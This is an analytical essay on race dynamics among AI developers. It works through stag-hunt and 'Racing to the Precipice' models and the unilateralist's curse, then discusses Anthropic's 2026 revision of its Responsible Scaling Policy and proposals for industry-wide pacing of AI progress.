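Grim forecasts about AI are often predictions about what competitors will do. A developer with an imperfect design argues that if it holds back, a less careful team will launch first. This reasoning is sound if the rivals will act the same way whatever the developer does. But they may be making the same argument about this developer, in which case each team's haste is part of the danger the others cite.

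### The argument in 2008

Legg told Yudkowsky that his group was unlikely to finish first, because it was one small team among many around the world, working on a harder version of the problem and allowing itself fewer methods. If another team finished first, Legg said, the group's work was unlikely to affect humanity's future. When Nesov remarked that good intentions protect nobody from a fatal mistake, Legg answered that being "totally committed to FAI theory" (the theory of Friendly AI) protects nobody either if another team launches first.

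Yudkowsky thought AGI researchers were afraid of the wrong thing. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that they could easily imagine a newspaper reporting another team's triumph, or their own company running out of money. He doubted that killing six billion people by mistake was as real to them. He advised them to ignore their rivals and the time pressure until they had seen what the problem itself required, because doing better than the other teams would not be enough.

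This is good advice for judging whether a design will work, since a rival's recklessness doesn't make the design safer. But it doesn't settle whether to launch, because that depends on the baseline chance, which a reckless rival can lower. Yudkowsky granted that in theory people should be able to see the problem and the competition at the same time.

Carl Shulman thought the argument from competitors was valid but easy to misuse. A simple game shows how much harm people can do when they are biased in their own favour.

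### A game with two developers

Two developers can each be careful or rush. If both are careful, humanity's chance of success is 40%, whichever launches first. If only one rushes, it launches first. Each developer believes its own rushed system would have a 15% chance of success and its rival's only 5%. If both rush, each is equally likely to launch first, so both put the chance of success at 10%.

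| One developer's estimate of success | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 40% | 5% |
| It rushes | 15% | 10% |

If both rivals are careful, neither wants to change, because rushing would cut the chance of success from 40% to 15%. If both rush, neither wants to slow down alone, because that would cut it from 10% to 5%. Both outcomes are stable, even though everyone agrees that success is four times as likely in the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

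Let *q* be the probability that the rival is careful. Care is the better choice if

0.40*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) > 0.15*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* > 1/6. A developer that is 80% sure its rival will rush should still be careful. It gains 25 percentage points if the rival turns out to be careful, and loses only five if not.

The bad outcome is stable only because each developer thinks its own system is the safer one, and they can't both be right. If they agreed that a rushed system has a 10% chance of success whoever builds it, a developer whose rival rushes would face the same 10% either way and have no reason to rush too. If they instead agreed that the first developer's rushed system has a 15% chance and the second's has 5%, the second should be careful whatever the first does, since rushing would only replace a better launch with a worse one. The first, knowing this, should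 be careful too.

So far the developers have cared only about success, whoever achieves it. The next table shows what happens if each would rather be the one to succeed, assuming that when both are careful, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Value of the rival's success, compared with one's own | Care is better if the rival is careful with a probability above | The developer rushes even against a careful rival if it gives its own rushed system a chance above |
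|---|---|---|
| The same | 17% | 40% |
| Half as much | 29% | 30% |
| Nothing | 60% | 20% |

Wanting to win makes trust more important, but even a developer that sees no value in its rival's success should be careful if it expects its rival to be careful too. The more serious threat, shown in the last column, is a developer that thinks a rushed launch is fairly safe. It will rush whatever its rival does, so no assurance from the rival will stop it.

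More rivals also make care harder to sustain, because one hurried team is enough to undo the benefit of the others' care. If a team has five rivals instead of one, and no preference for winning, each rival must be about two-thirds likely to be careful before care is the team's better choice.

People already disagreed in 2008 about how likely rivals are to be careful. Yudkowsky took some comfort from the idea that people above a certain level of cleverness would not rush into disaster. A later reader, William_Quixote, found this less comforting because clever people can have different values. He gave the example of oil executives, who seem very capable yet expose other people to large risks. A clever and decent person may also work for an institution that pushes them to act on its values instead of their own.

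### How precautions shrink in a race

Shulman later co-wrote a more general model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams picks a level of safety *s* anywhere from 0 to 1, rather than choosing only between care and haste. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and µ. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners.

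A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all the teams choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win, so it gains *se*ε/µ.
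2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting their precautions when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team settles for *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity instead, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

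Armstrong and colleagues then found that the risk usually rises when teams know more about each other. Their formulas give these figures for two teams with full enmity.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 12% |

A team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by cutting precautions, while a team that can't tell it is behind has no special reason to take chances. If everyone knows everyone's capability, even a very strong leader will cut precautions when the second team is close. The leader's level of safety is then its lead divided by *e*, so it takes full precautions only when its lead is large.

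When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. In most cases, though, Armstrong and colleagues favour fewer teams and less enmity, and they suggest mergers, joint projects and agreement on common aims. They also note that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust.

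The result about information concerns only how capable the teams are, so it doesn't support secrecy in general. Learning that a rival is careful would help the two developers in the stag hunt, and learning that rushed systems are more dangerous than people thought would make both of them more cautious. The model also allows any team to achieve complete safety by going slowly. Someone who shares Nesov's view that safety is a tiny target will doubt that this is possible, and will expect even a friendly race to end badly.

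### The launch that only one developer approves

Developers can launch too often even when none of them is racing and all want what is best for everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered groups in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because the most optimistic member can take it without the others' agreement.

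Suppose a launch would be a mistake, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. The chance that at least one of them launches is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%.

With ten developers, it is 65%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

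The argument was published as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which recommends that people in this position defer to the group more than their own judgement suggests. If the five developers decided by majority vote, for example, a bad launch would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. But this improvement depends on their errors being independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, the chance of a bad launch would be 10% with or without a vote.

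Giving every developer a veto would prevent even more bad launches, but it would also block more good ones. If each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good launch, at least one will block it 41% of the time. For Nesov's builders, who face almost certain doom without a launch, that would be a serious loss.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects any group of agents. Agents who know about it can allow for it. Suppose good and bad launches are equally common, and each developer judges nine out of ten launches correctly. One of five developers thinks a launch is good but sees that the other four, who were free to launch, have declined. The odds that the launch is good are only 1 to 729, so the developer should hold back too. This reasoning works only if the others declined because they thought the launch was bad. If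 they had run out of money, or were themselves waiting to see what everyone else did, their inaction would be much weaker evidence against the launch.

Another critic, in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, doubts that deferring to the group is wise and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a fair objection to a general rule, since people who defied the majority have often been right, but it carries less weight for a final launch. Societies could survive many bad unilateral decisions and keep the benefits of the good ones, whereas after one bad launch there would be no further decisions.

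The curse also gives careful developers a reason to worry about being first. A developer with four rivals of this kind faces a 34% chance that at least one will launch by mistake. With the success rates from the stag hunt, that chance is far too low to justify rushing, because there is still a 66% chance that all four will hold back.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, changed its safety policy because of the argument from competitors. It had adopted the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company had committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

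Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge, citing a "collective action problem". Its reasoning was the same as Legg's, but applied to a whole industry. Overall risk depends on many developers, so if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

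In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards were probably beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had called its highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the remaining safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

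The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps two promises to delay, and both depend on where competitors stand.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
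| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| It is level with careless competitors | No promise to delay |

The first promise resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, who is as careful as its lead allows. The second is to be careful if everyone else is. It requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, whereas in the two-developer game one chance in six was enough to justify care. A company may reasonably demand stronger evidence before it binds itself than before it makes a single decision, and Anthropic has several rivals. Still, in many cases care would be the better choice and the policy does not require it.

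The policy puts some checks on the argument from competitors. If Anthropic uses this argument to justify a risky decision, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good the new model would do, and what it has done to press for regulation. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make the added risk look small. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve a decision that relies heavily on such a comparison. These rules address the bias that Shulman warned about, although the people who apply them all have some tie to the company. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

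In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. They also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

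The two-developer game supports part of this complaint. If a rival cares about humanity's survival and is sure that Anthropic will be careful, its own best choice is to be careful, so an unconditional pledge can improve a rival's behaviour. But the same pledge lowers the chance of success from 10% to 5% if the rival will rush regardless. The pledge also helps only if rivals believe it, and Anthropic thought it might soon have become impossible to keep.

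Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. The April revisions made clear that the company might pause in other circumstances too, and let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of its promises applies. This is a statement of intent and does not restore the old pledge.

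The July version also changed the meaning of "highly capable", which determines when the two promises to delay apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would not count the second condition as met if AI did much of the research but the overall pace stayed steady because other sources of progress were slowing.

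### Agreeing on a pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay was an attempt to change the behaviour of competitors, which the February policy had taken as given. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less receptive and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

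The evaluators matter because a promise to be careful is hard to check from outside. If they could confirm that each company was keeping its promises, the companies would have more reason to trust one another, and in the two-developer game a company doesn't need much trust to choose care. Their reports could also do harm, because evaluators inside a company will learn how close it is to a breakthrough, and in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge usually makes rivals cut their precautions. The evaluators would do best to publish what they find about a company's safeguards and keep its progress confidential, except where the safeguards can't be judged without that information.
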